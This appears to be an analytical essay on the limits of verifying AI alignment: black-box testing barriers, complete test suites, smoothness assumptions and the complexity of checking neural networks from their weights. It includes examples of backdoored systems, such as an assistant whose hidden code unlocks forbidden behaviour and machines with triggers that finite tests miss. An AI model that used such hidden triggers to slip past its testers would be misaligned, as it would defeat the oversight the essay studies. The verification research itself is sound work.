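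This contrast is standard in learning theory. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), learning a threshold to within an error ε takes on the order of 1/ε labeled examples if the learner cannot choose them, but only about log(1/ε) if it can choose them by binary search. Such exponential savings typically occur only for fairly simple classes and when the answers contain little noise. For functions with yes-or-no outputs, the savings can never be more than exponential, because 2^q − 1 fixed queries can always replace q adaptive ones, a well-known fact that *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) restates. An adaptive plan has one possible first query, two possible second queries, four possible third queries and so on, and a tester can simply make all of them. For q = 9 the total is 511, exactly the number of fixed queries needed to cut the line into 512 equal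 parts.

The same method repairs the proof for adaptive verifiers, at least when outputs are yes or no and one limit on the number of queries applies to every system in the class. We let S be the set of all inputs that the verifier might try on any system. These conditions keep S finite, so the repaired Assumption 2 guarantees that there is an aligned system and a misaligned system that give the same output on every input in S.

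The repair fails if the outputs can be long strings. Imagine a class of assistants, each with a maintenance code that can be any length. When someone asks for the code, the assistant gives it. When someone enters the code, a misaligned assistant unlocks a forbidden behavior and an aligned one refuses. Both refuse everything else. Any finite list of inputs omits some code, and two assistants with that code, one aligned and one misaligned, give the same answers to the whole list. The class therefore satisfies even the repaired assumption, yet an auditor can tell whether an assistant is aligned with only two queries, by asking for the code and then entering it.

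The argument fails for adaptive testers because Assumption 2 lets the pair of systems depend on S, while an adaptive tester's S depends on the system. A proof that covers adaptive testers must first fix one aligned system, then find a misaligned counterpart for every small set of queries. The neuron with a secret string meets this stricter requirement because the aligned neuron answers 0 to every query, so its answers don't help an adaptive tester choose the next one.

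### A verifier that can read θ

Under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, whereas so far it has received only the system's answers. In the threshold example, the system is just the number θ, so a program can read θ and certify the system if θ is at most 0.05. This program is sound and complete, and it is tractable because it makes no queries and takes about as many steps as θ has digits.

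Step 3 of the proof fails for a program that reads the weights. The systems θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 may give the same answers, but the program reads two different numbers, so it need not reach the same verdict on both. The time limit in step 1 doesn't prevent this, since reading n bits of weights takes only about n steps.

The March version came closer to stating the missing condition. One of its assumptions was that the verifier has only "finite evaluation access", but the accompanying text also allowed it to use "weight statistics", which would be enough to tell 0.04 from 0.06. The theorem holds only for verifiers whose verdict depends solely on the answers to queries. For a network with billions of weights, reading them is much less informative than reading θ, because no single weight shows what the network will do. But the obstacle is then the computation needed to interpret the weights,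 which is a different barrier from the one in Theorem 2.

### What P = NP would change

The difference between the two barriers is clear if we suppose that P = NP, so that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Agarwal says that the statistical barrier would remain, and she is right for black-box verifiers.

The claim is false for a large and much-studied family of problems when the verifier reads the weights. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) ask whether a ReLU network has some input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and leads to an output that satisfies another. If the second list describes the forbidden outputs, the network is misaligned when such an input exists. They prove that this problem is in NP, so a misaligned network always has a short proof of its misalignment.

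The proof is a list of which units are active. Once we fix that list, every unit computes a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming quickly finds a failing input or shows that this pattern allows none. Take the dose controller with a hidden bump:

g(x) = 5 + 30ρ(x − 2) − 60ρ(x − 2.5) + 30ρ(x − 3).

The controller has three units, so there are eight patterns to consider. If only the first unit is active, the reading x is between 2 and 2.5 and the dose is 5 + 30(x − 2), which exceeds the limit of 10 when x is above about 2.17. This pattern alone proves that the controller is misaligned. A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ patterns, too many to check one by one when the network is large. But if P = NP, a verifier could quickly determine whether any pattern leads to a failure and certify the network if none does, so it would be sound, complete and tractable.

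(The details matter here, because an earlier proof that the problem is in NP had a hole. It didn't show that a failing input can be written with a reasonable number of digits, and a proof too long to write down is not quick to check. Sälzer and Lange fill the hole. They also note that if the number of ReLU units is bounded, the problem is solvable in polynomial time even without P = NP.)

Certification is the reverse question, whether every allowed input leads to an allowed output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that this question is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide. Problems in coNP are those for which a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, and they too would become easy if P = NP. But if a network keeps feeding its output back into itself, with no limit on the number of rounds, even approximating its worst output is undecidable, whether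 or not P = NP.

P = NP is a poor assumption to plan on. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded as a warm-up to it since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself is still unproved. Supposing that P = NP is useful only for telling the barriers apart.

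It also gives a better argument for Agarwal's March claim that her barriers are independent. Her corollary mostly restates the three impossibility results one after another. But P = NP would remove the computational barrier for ReLU networks without removing the query barrier, and access to the weights removes the query barrier without removing the computational one, so at least those two are independent.

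### A property that tolerates some failures

In the threshold example, a system can fail on 5 percent of inputs and still count as aligned. The property is therefore a claim about a failure rate rather than a universal property. Here ε = 0.05, and all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The difference matters for a tester who chooses inputs at random.

Theorem 2 assumes that the query set S is fixed before the two systems are chosen. With random queries, we have to choose the systems first. The systems θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ on 2 percent of inputs, so the chance that 500 random queries all miss the difference is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. If a rule allows no failures, the second system can differ from the first on just one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, and random queries will almost never find it. If the rule allows failures on up to 5 percent of inputs and the first system is safely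 below that limit, a second system that exceeds the limit must differ from the first on a much larger share of inputs.

Without even using the fact that the systems are thresholds, a tester can draw 10,000 inputs at random, count the unwanted outputs, and certify the system if there are at most 440. A system with a failure rate of 4 percent should produce about 400 unwanted outputs and will pass about 98 percent of the time. Any system with a failure rate above 5 percent should produce more than 500 and will pass less than 1 percent of the time. An aligned system with a failure rate of 4.9 percent will usually be denied certification, because no test of this size can reliably distinguish 4.9 percent from 5.1 percent.

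So the verifier isn't sound in the strict sense, because it occasionally certifies a misaligned system. Agarwal accepts results of this kind as "probabilistic assurance, not a certificate", which is fair if "certificate" means zero risk of error. But her theorem, applied to her own example, then rules out a standard of certainty that few people would ask of a property with a 5 percent tolerance.

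### Replies to the theorem

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published criticism of the proof. The nearest thing to a reply is *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026), which derives the conflict between soundness, completeness and tractability without sampling, for systems that can rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking such a system in a fixed finite environment is possible in principle but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Across all finite environments, he argues, it is undecidable. He attributes the difficulty to expressivity rather than to halting or sampling.

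His result concerns verifiers that can read the whole system, which Theorem 2 does not cover, so it complements hers. But his conclusion about sampling is wrong. The secret-string neuron is about as inexpressive as a system can be and is easy to check from its weights, so it is hard to test only because the sample is limited. He also objects that a certificate for one fixed environment does not carry over to others. That is a serious problem for a system that keeps rewriting itself, but it may not matter to someone certifying one fixed model for one fixed use.

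*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* groups the theorem with results on how much computation problems require and calls them all worst-case results. The label fits Theorem 2 quite literally, because in the threshold example the worst case is a single system, θ = 0.05, and every other aligned system can be certified.

### The theorem with its conditions stated

The checks lead to the following version.

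*Fix a property before testing begins, and let q be a number of queries. Suppose the model class contains an aligned system f such that, for every set S of at most q inputs, the class also contains a misaligned system that gives the same outputs as f on S. Then no deterministic verifier that makes at most q queries, and bases its verdict on the answers alone, is both sound and complete. If it is sound, it declines f.*

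The four-step procedure for building a rival proves the result, with S as the set of inputs that the verifier tries on f. The result holds for adaptive verifiers and finite domains, whether or not P = NP.

| Model class | Aligned system with a rival for every S | Queries the barrier covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 above θ, aligned if θ ≤ 0.05 | only θ = 0.05 | any finite number |
| Outputs 1 at θ and above, aligned if θ ≤ 0.05 | none | none, since one query settles it |
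| Assistants that give out their maintenance code | none | none, since two queries settle it |
| Neurons with a secret string of d bits | the neuron that always outputs 0 | up to 2ᵈ − 1 |

Ruling out every tractable verifier requires q to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the system. For the neurons, whose size is roughly d, q does grow that fast.

For a verifier that chooses queries at random, the strength of the conclusion depends on δ, the probability that the verifier, when run on f, tries at least one input on which f and a given misaligned system g differ. Its chances of certifying f and g differ by at most δ. For a universal property, δ can be as small as q/N with q queries and N possible inputs, so the barrier is almost as strong as before. For θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06, with 500 random queries, δ is above 0.9999, so the bound no longer prevents the verifier from telling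 f and g apart.

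## Finding assumptions under which a finite test set is enough

A few tests can show how a system behaves on infinitely many inputs if the tester knows enough about the system beforehand. Rodríguez and colleagues give a small example. A program f maps whole numbers to whole numbers, and the tester knows that it is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The tester counts it as aligned if it is increasing. Testing it on 3 and 5 is enough, because f is increasing if f(3) < f(5) and decreasing otherwise.

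The tester still knows very little about the program. If f(3) = 10 and f(5) = 20, then f(4) could be anything from 11 to 19, and f(1000) any number from 1,015 up. The tests only had to show whether the program is aligned or misaligned. Since both the model class and the input domain are infinite here, Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that what matters is "the simplicity of the border between correctness and incorrectness".

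The conclusion depends almost entirely on the advance knowledge. Without it, the same two answers would also fit a program that rises from 3 to 5 and falls everywhere else.

### Complete test suites

A set of inputs is a *complete test suite* for a model class if, for every aligned system f and every misaligned system g in the class, it contains an input on which f and g give different outputs. Different pairs may need different inputs. If systems answer partly at random, the suite must contain, for each pair, an input on which f and g have no possible output in common.

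A tester with a complete suite runs every test and checks whether any aligned system in the class could have given those answers. If so, no misaligned system could have given them, so the tester certifies the system. This verifier is sound and complete, although working out which systems fit the answers may take a long time.

A model class has a finite complete test suite exactly when the repaired Assumption 2 is false for it. (An adaptive tester can sometimes manage without one, as with the assistants that give out their maintenance code.)

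A finite class of deterministic systems has a finite complete suite if each aligned system differs from each misaligned one on at least one input. For N systems, N − 1 tests are enough. We group together the systems that have given the same answers so far, which puts them all in one group at the start. As long as some group contains both an aligned and a misaligned system, we can choose a test that splits it. Each such test adds at least one group, and there can never be more than N groups. But N may be too large to make this practical, even if we limit the length of a program's code, since there are 10⁴⁰ strings of 20 characters from an alphabet of 100.

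Rodríguez and colleagues sort testing problems into five classes, each containing the ones before it. Each example below belongs to its own class but not to the one above it.

| Class | What the tester can achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A finite complete suite | Machines with at most n states |
| II | Finite suites that separate any desired share of the pairs, short of all of them | One correct machine among machines with any finite number of states |
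| III | A complete suite that is infinite but can be run one test after another | Machines with a single fault, which appears after some number of presses of one button |
| IV | A complete suite too large to put in a sequence | Machines that may fail at one exact instant |
| V | Possibly no complete suite at all | Machines that may answer b or c, and can go on answering b forever |

The shares in Class II can mislead by making it sound almost as good as Class I. A deterministic machine with two inputs and two outputs can answer the eight possible sequences of three inputs in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways. If only one design is correct, those eight tests separate it from more than 99.99 percent of the incorrect machines, by the counting method that Rodríguez and colleagues use. But most of the incorrect machines in this count go wrong almost immediately, and a combination lock that misbehaves only at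 the fourth input passes all eight tests.

Their Class III example contains only some of the machines in the Class II example, yet each test now eliminates at most one of infinitely many rivals. Ruling out possible systems never makes a complete test suite incomplete, but it can lower the share of rivals that an incomplete suite eliminates. A certifier who reports such a share needs a reason to think that the real system resembles the machines counted.

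### Bounds on degree and number of states

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) describe a tester's hypotheses as expressing the gap between passing the tests and being correct, and note that the size of the test set depends on how strong they are. The sizes vary widely:

| What the tester knows in advance | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|
| Strictly increasing or strictly decreasing | 2, to settle which |
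| The output never falls when any input rises, and must stay below a limit | 1, with every input at its highest |
| A polynomial of degree at most k | k + 1 |
| A deterministic machine with p inputs and at most n states | All p²ⁿ⁺¹ sequences of length 2n + 1 |
| d inputs between 0 and 1, output changes by at most L per unit, and each test shows a margin of m | About (L/2m)ᵈ |

The polynomial bound holds because two distinct polynomials of degree at most k agree at no more than k points. After k + 1 queries, only one candidate remains, and the tester can calculate its value at every other input. The earlier dose controller gave 5 milligrams at readings 1 to 5. If the tester knows that its formula has degree at most 4, the dose must be 5 milligrams at every reading. The other polynomial that passed those tests had degree 5, so this knowledge excludes it.

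The calculation assumes exact answers. With degree at most 4, the dose at a reading of 6 must be

f(6) = 5f(5) − 10f(4) + 10f(3) − 5f(2) + f(1).

If each measured dose could be off by 0.1 milligrams, the calculated dose could be off by 0.1 × (5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1) = 3.1 milligrams. Even then, the dose stays below the limit of 10. With ten readings and a degree of at most 9, the same calculation one step past the last reading could be off by 102 milligrams, so the tests would give no useful guarantee there.

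A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with internal states, two buttons labeled 0 and 1, and a light. Someone presses the buttons in various orders for an hour, and the light is always on after a 1 and off after a 0. The obvious design has two states, but another machine behaves identically until someone presses 1 four times in a row.

A person pressing buttons at random would find that fault after 30 presses on average. If the fault instead required 40 presses of 1 in a row, finding it by pressing a random button every second would take about 70,000 years on average. A tester could deliberately press 1 40 times, but the trigger could be any pattern of any length. For any finite test suite, some machine behaves normally for as many presses as the longest test contains and then misbehaves. So no finite suite is complete unless the tester can bound the number of states.

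Rodríguez and colleagues report that for a machine with at most n states, it is enough to try every sequence of up to 2n + 1 inputs. A short argument lowers this bound to 2n − 1. Two such machines have at most 2n states in total, and we can group together the states that respond alike to every input sequence of a given length. Each time we allow one more input, either some group splits or no group will ever split again. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting ends by length 2n − 1. Two machines that agree on all sequences of that length therefore agree on all sequences.

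This test suite is finite but grows very fast as n increases. The two-button box has 2,048 sequences of length 2n + 1 when n = 5 and about 2.2 trillion when n = 20.

Testers who have a correct design to compare against can use much smaller test suites, because the exponential growth that Yannakakis found depends only on how many extra states the software might have. But Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that a black-box tester usually has "no sensible way" to show that this number is small. Adding one yes-or-no variable to the software can double its number of states.

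Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption. The tester chooses a list of input sequences that together reach every state of the correct design, then assumes that every state of the real machine is at most k further inputs away from the end of one of those sequences. For a design with seven states and ten inputs, k = 2 allows machines with as many as 711 states, whereas allowing two extra states admits machines with at most nine. They prove that two widely used test-generation methods, Wp and HSI, already cover this larger class, but three other methods do not always cover it.

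Testers who use the first two methods can therefore make a much weaker assumption without running more tests, but they still have to assume something about how deep a fault can be. If k is 2, a backdoor that opens after 13 correct characters may be outside the class.

### Smoothness, and why it helps little for text

Benning (2021), in *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning*, gives the basic reason for assuming smoothness. If a function can take any value at an untested input, no number of tests elsewhere can bound its value there. But if the output changes by at most L per unit change in the input, a condition called *Lipschitz continuity*, then a test that shows a safety margin of m guarantees safety at every input within a distance of m/L.

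The dose controller gives 5 milligrams at each tested reading, 5 below the limit of 10. Every reading between 0 and 6 is within 1 unit of a tested one. If the dose changes by at most 5 milligrams per unit, the original five tests prove that it never exceeds 10. If it can change by 30 milligrams per unit, as in the bump rival, each test covers only a sixth of a unit on either side, and the tester needs 18 evenly spaced tests.

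With several inputs, the tests must cover every combination of input values. Suppose each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1, and the distance between two combinations is the largest difference in any one input. If L = 10 and m = 0.5, each test covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so the tester needs 10 tests for one input, 1,000 for three, and 10ᵈ for d.

In the worst case, no choice of queries does better than an even grid. Nesterov proves this for the closely related problem of finding a function's lowest value. Here, fewer than 10ᵈ queries leave at least one small cube untested, and the function can have a bump inside that cube just high enough to use up the whole margin. For 11 inputs, L = 2 and a required accuracy of 0.01, the grid has about 10²² points, which Benning says would take millions of years of computation.

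If a system's output never falls when any input rises, one test with every input at its highest value gives the largest output, however many inputs there are and however abruptly the output changes. An assumption about the direction of change, if true, can therefore reduce the number of tests needed far more than an assumption about its steepness.

The smoothness assumption fits text poorly. To apply it, we need a distance between prompts, such as the number of tokens in which they differ. But the assistant that guards a password should refuse a user who gets one character wrong and cooperate with a user who gets them all right, even though their prompts are nearly identical. An assumption that small edits never change the answer much would therefore exclude every assistant that guards the password correctly.

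Even where such an assumption is reasonable, it leaves far too many tests to run. Suppose testing a 1,000-token prompt guaranteed safety for every prompt that differs from it in at most ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one test would cover about 2.6 × 10⁷³ of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, so covering them all would still take more than 10⁴⁹²⁶ tests.

Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and assuming smoothness makes more sense for those numbers than for the tokens themselves. But a long prompt becomes a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and the number of tests needed to cover a space with a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

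### Certifying a robot's plan from scarce data

Robots have fewer dimensions than text, and physics gives some reason to expect smooth behavior. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot whose developers have a simulator but only a few measurements of the real machine. Each measurement records the robot's state, the command and the next state. Before the robot carries out a plan, which is a fixed sequence of commands, a certifier must calculate a *tube*, a set of regions guaranteed to contain the robot at each moment. The certifier certifies the plan if the tube stays clear of every obstacle.

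Suppose the plan takes the robot through a state far from any measurement. We can take a description of the real robot that fits all the data and change it only near that state, in two ways. In one version the robot ends the step farther along by a distance *a*, and in the other it ends farther back by the same distance. Because both versions fit every measurement, the certifier must allow for both. Their endpoints are 2*a* apart, so the tube must extend at least *a* on either side of its center.

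If nothing limits the simulator's error away from the data, a can be as large as we like. Huang and colleagues' first theorem is that a sound certifier must then either decline or return a tube of infinite width. They call this a trilemma because a certifier cannot be sound, return a finite tube and leave the simulator's error unrestricted all at once.

Their second theorem assumes limits on both the size of the error and how sharply it can vary. The tube's width can then be finite, but it has a positive lower bound that depends on how the rest of the plan affects a small deviation. If every step of a linear system doubles a deviation, an uncertainty of 1 centimeter grows to 8 centimeters after three more steps. For nonlinear systems, the bound includes a correction proportional to a². Certification may still be possible, because the obstacle may be further away than the tube is wide.

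The location of the measurements matters as well as their number. In simulated tests with 400 measurements, placing them in the regions that a learned policy's plans visit raised the share of safe plans that were certified from 69.5 to 97.1 percent. In a simpler simulation, Huang and colleagues tested a competing method that fits one error bound to all the data and applies it everywhere. It certified every plan that left the measured region, and half of those plans were unsafe.

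### A list of candidate programs

Instead of describing the class of possible systems by a formula, such as a bound on degree, states or steepness, a tester can list what the system might be. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, by Bergadano and Gunetti, takes this approach from Budd and Angluin (1982), who distinguished two notions of correctness. Under the first, a correct program is known, and a test set is *reliable* if agreement with that program on the tests implies agreement on every input. Under the second, no correct program is known, but the tester has a set of candidates that should include one. A test set is then *adequate* for a program P if every candidate that agrees with P on the tests agrees with it on every input.

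A shop's software might give a discount on orders of 11 or more items. If every candidate rule has the form "t or more items" for some whole number t, orders of 10 and 11 items form an adequate test set. The software gives no discount at 10 items and a discount at 11, and only the rule with t = 11 produces both results. If the shop's owner confirms both results, the software is correct. If the owner wanted the discount to start at 10, the test with 10 items exposes the error.

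If the discount is also meant for members only, no candidate is correct. The software would pass two test orders from members but still give discounts to non-members. Passing an adequate test set guarantees correctness only if the list of candidates contains a correct program.

Bergadano and Gunetti generate adequate tests by searching a list of candidate programs for one that agrees with P on all the tests so far. Their procedure then looks for an input on which the two programs differ and adds it to the tests. If there is no such input, the candidate is equivalent to P and the procedure removes it from the list. The procedure stops when no remaining candidate agrees with P on all the tests. For a finite list, this always works if there is a method for deciding whether two programs are equivalent. No such method exists in general, so their implementation limits how long it searches for a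 difference.

Software testers often rely on the *competent programmer hypothesis*, the assumption that the written program differs only slightly from the correct one. Kilpeläinen and Mannila state this assumption in *Generation of test cases for simple Prolog programs*, list the kinds of error the program might contain, and generate tests that rule all of them out.

The hypothesis is plausible for code that a person wrote line by line, but much harder to defend for a large neural network. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and there is usually no correct network that differs from the trained one only slightly. Even where the hypothesis holds, random testing can miss small errors. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) changed single weights in small networks that had been exactly correct. Random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that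 introduced an error.

### How to judge an assumption

Each of these assumptions is a universal property. "The dose never changes by more than 5 milligrams per unit" is a claim about every pair of inputs, and a system whose dose spikes briefly between the tested inputs violates it while still giving the same answer on every test. Testing therefore cannot confirm the assumption, although it can refute it, for example by finding two nearby inputs with very different doses. The same is true of a bound on degree or on the number of states.

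Huang and colleagues tried this with a deliberately false assumption, a smoothness bound about 32 times too small. Their certifier checks every pair of measurements against the declared bound and withholds approval if any pair contradicts it. No pair did, and with noiseless data the certifier approved a plan that drove the robot into the obstacle. When they halved the declared bound, the check detected the error in only 9 of 140 conditions.

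The certifier therefore needs evidence beyond the system's answers, and the system's design can provide it by limiting the number of possible states. According to an MIT lecture, a machine with K bits of memory has at most 2ᴷ states, and connecting a machine of M states to one of N states gives at most M × N states. Such a bound can be certain but too large to be useful. A machine with 30 bits of memory may have about a billion states, and the test suite guaranteed to be sufficient would consist of every possible sequence of about two billion inputs.

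A developer can also change the design to make the property easy to establish. If the dose controller passes its output through a limiter that replaces anything above 10 with 10, the dose stays within the limit whatever the network does. The certifier then has to check the limiter and its connection to the pump.

Knowing how the company trained a system usually gives weaker support. A training penalty on abrupt changes in output makes bumps less likely, but the company can apply it only at the inputs it tries. Trusting the company not to plant a backdoor rules out planted rivals, but Berner and colleagues' wavy curve shows that training can produce bumps by itself. Such evidence may justify claiming that a failure is unlikely, but certifying that it will never happen requires an assumption that excludes every misaligned rival.

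Researchers can sometimes prove the assumption from a network's weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined a network that calculates how far each cell of a maze is from the goal. Its weights show that it applies the same rule to every cell at every step, and that the rule depends only on the cell and its four neighbors. That leaves 80 local arrangements. The researchers checked them all and proved by induction that the distances are right in mazes of every size, as long as the network runs for more steps than the largest distance and no more than about 1.39 million. Someone who saw only the outputs would have no grounds for assuming that the same rule applies everywhere.

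Another of their networks calculates shortest routes between points joined by links of length 1 to 5. It passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, where no route can be longer than 995. Its weights show that it can't represent a distance above 4,096, and it gives wrong answers for any longer route.

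## Reading the weights instead, and what that costs in computation

A verifier that can read a system's weights can calculate what the system does on a whole set of inputs at once, without running it on any of them. The simplest method is *interval propagation*. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works through the network one operation at a time, calculating a range that must contain each result. If a is between 2 and 3 and b is between 1 and 2, then a + b is between 3 and 5, and a − b is between 0 and 2. A ReLU unit raises any negative end of a range to 0.

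The final range contains every output the network can produce, though it may also contain some that the network can't. *Abstract interpretation* is the general name for methods that enclose a system's behavior in this way. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these methods are sound because any property shared by everything in the enclosing set also holds for the network.

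### Intervals by hand

A verifier that reads the weights can prove in one step, without any queries, that f(x) = relu(x) + 1 is at least 1 for every real number x. As x ranges from −∞ to ∞, relu(x) ranges from 0 to ∞, so f(x) ranges from 1 to ∞. An infinite domain therefore does not by itself prevent such a verifier from proving a claim about every input.

The aligned neuron that always outputs 0 is just as easy to certify from its weights, although a sound black-box tester needs 2ᵈ queries to certify it. Interval propagation lets every input range from 0 to 1, multiplies each range by a weight of zero, and shows that the output is always 0.

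The method can also fail to certify something true. Let f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), with x between 2 and 3. Both units are active there, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1 throughout, and the claim f(x) ≥ 0.5 is true. Interval propagation gives:

- relu(x) is in [2, 3];
- relu(x − 1) is in [1, 2];
- the difference is in [2 − 2, 3 − 1] = [0, 2].

The lower bound is 0, so the verifier issues no certificate. It treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, but a difference of 0 would require x to be 2 in the first term and 3 in the second.

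Splitting the interval in half solves the problem. For x in [2, 2.5], the difference is in [2 − 1.5, 2.5 − 1] = [0.5, 1.5]. For x in [2.5, 3], it is in [2.5 − 2, 3 − 1.5] = [0.5, 1.5]. Both halves have a lower bound of 0.5, so the verifier certifies the claim.

A piece of width w gives the bounds 1 − w and 1 + w. Certifying f(x) ≥ 0.99 therefore takes 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces can certify the bound f(x) ≥ 1, which is also true.

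Better methods keep track of how each quantity depends on x. Many use *zonotopes*, shapes that record these dependencies and stay exact when the network adds values or multiplies them by weights. For x in [2, 3], such a method computes x − (x − 1) as exactly 1. It loses precision only at a unit whose input could be either positive or negative. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual remedy of replacing the unit with a straight line plus an error interval.

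For x between 0 and 2, for example, relu(x − 1) is always between 0.5(x − 1) and 0.5(x − 1) + 0.5. So f(x) is between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and its range lies within [0, 1.5]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2], and the true range is [0, 1].

### Why splitting becomes expensive

With one input, halving the domain doubles the computation. With d inputs, halving every range produces 2ᵈ boxes, and this growth can be unavoidable with plain interval propagation. For example, let F be the average of f(x₁), ..., f(x_d), with every input between 2 and 3. The true value of F is again 1. On a box with side lengths w₁, ..., w_d, interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 minus the average side length. To certify F ≥ 0.5, every box must therefore have an average side length of at most 0.5.

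The product of several positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so each such box has a volume of at most 0.5ᵈ. The whole domain has volume 1, so the verifier needs at least 2ᵈ boxes, however it places them. For 10 inputs, that is 1,024 boxes. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the verifier would need more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes.

Zonotopes settle this example in one pass because every unit is active. When some units could be either active or inactive, a verifier can split on the units instead of the inputs, but the number of combinations can double with each undecided unit. *Branch and bound* avoids checking most of these combinations by calculating bounds first and splitting only the cases that the bounds don't settle.

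The computation needed to prove a property of a network depends on how the weights represent the function as well as on the function itself. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided. The new network computes exactly the same outputs, so a black-box tester would not notice any difference, but proving the same property of it is harder.

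### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is hard because such a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them.

The competition includes networks built this way, with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. Here is one construction that fits these numbers.

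1. For the clause "a or b or not c", use the unit relu(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
2. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of all the clause units. It reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. For each variable x, use two units to compute relu(x) − relu(2x − 1). This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between.
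4. Let the second output be the sum of these differences. It is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

Suppose we call the network misaligned if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second output 0. Then it is misaligned exactly when the formula has a solution. A sound, complete and tractable verifier for ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP.

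Agarwal's Theorem 1, the semantic barrier, rests partly on this result. Agarwal states it for "any non-trivial alignment property", which is too broad for ReLU networks. The property "the output at x = 0 is at most 10" holds for some networks and not for others, so it is non-trivial, but checking it takes only one run of the network. In her proof, Agarwal also correctly notes that the number of regions on which a network is linear can grow faster than any polynomial. This does not prove that verification is slow, because a single bound can cover many regions at once.

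A stronger result holds for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position attends only to the one other position with the highest score. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. If accepting an input stands for the forbidden behavior, certifying the transformer means showing that it accepts no input.

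In the proof, the transformer checks a long calculation written out in its input. In a small example, it accepts only inputs that list all sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a symbol after each. Neighboring symbols must also obey given rules. With N bits, a transformer of size polynomial in N can check a calculation by a machine with exponentially many memory cells, and the shortest input it accepts may have a length doubly exponential in N. For N = 10, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ symbols, ignoring constants.

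This result holds whether or not P = NP, because some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. But it requires inputs of unlimited length. If prompts can be at most 1,000 tokens long, failures that only appear after 2¹⁰²⁴ symbols no longer count, and a failing prompt is a short proof of misalignment, because anyone can run the transformer on it and check the output. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is then in NP.

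*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes describing the allowed inputs with a compact set of rules, instead of listing them, and analyzing the model in a similar form. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this can require a very large amount of computation in the worst case, because for some transformers the smallest equivalent finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

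Rice's theorem is the stronger result that, for programs in general, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what a program computes. Obeying the password rule is one such property. For any program P, we can build an assistant that runs P and reveals the password if P stops. This assistant is misaligned exactly when P stops, so a verifier that was always right would also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

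The theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Agarwal acknowledges that a deployed language model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision is not such a system. The model has finitely many possible inputs and finishes its calculation on each, so checking them all would, in principle, show whether it has any given property. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the theorem concerns only what a program does, and that properties of its description, such as having at most 100 states, remain decidable. Even for programs in general, the theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, so a proof that a particular program is safe may still be possible.

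### What changed in October 2026

The claim that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is weaker than the claim that it takes exponential time. For the stronger claim, researchers have usually relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* of Impagliazzo and Paturi (1999), the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. The network construction above would extend this bound to neural networks, because the number of hidden units is proportional to the number of variables and clauses.

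The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 at n = 65,536, 0.75 at n = 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 at n = 2²⁵⁶. The same paper calculates that algorithms of one broad type, which includes Anthropic's, bring no gain for general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

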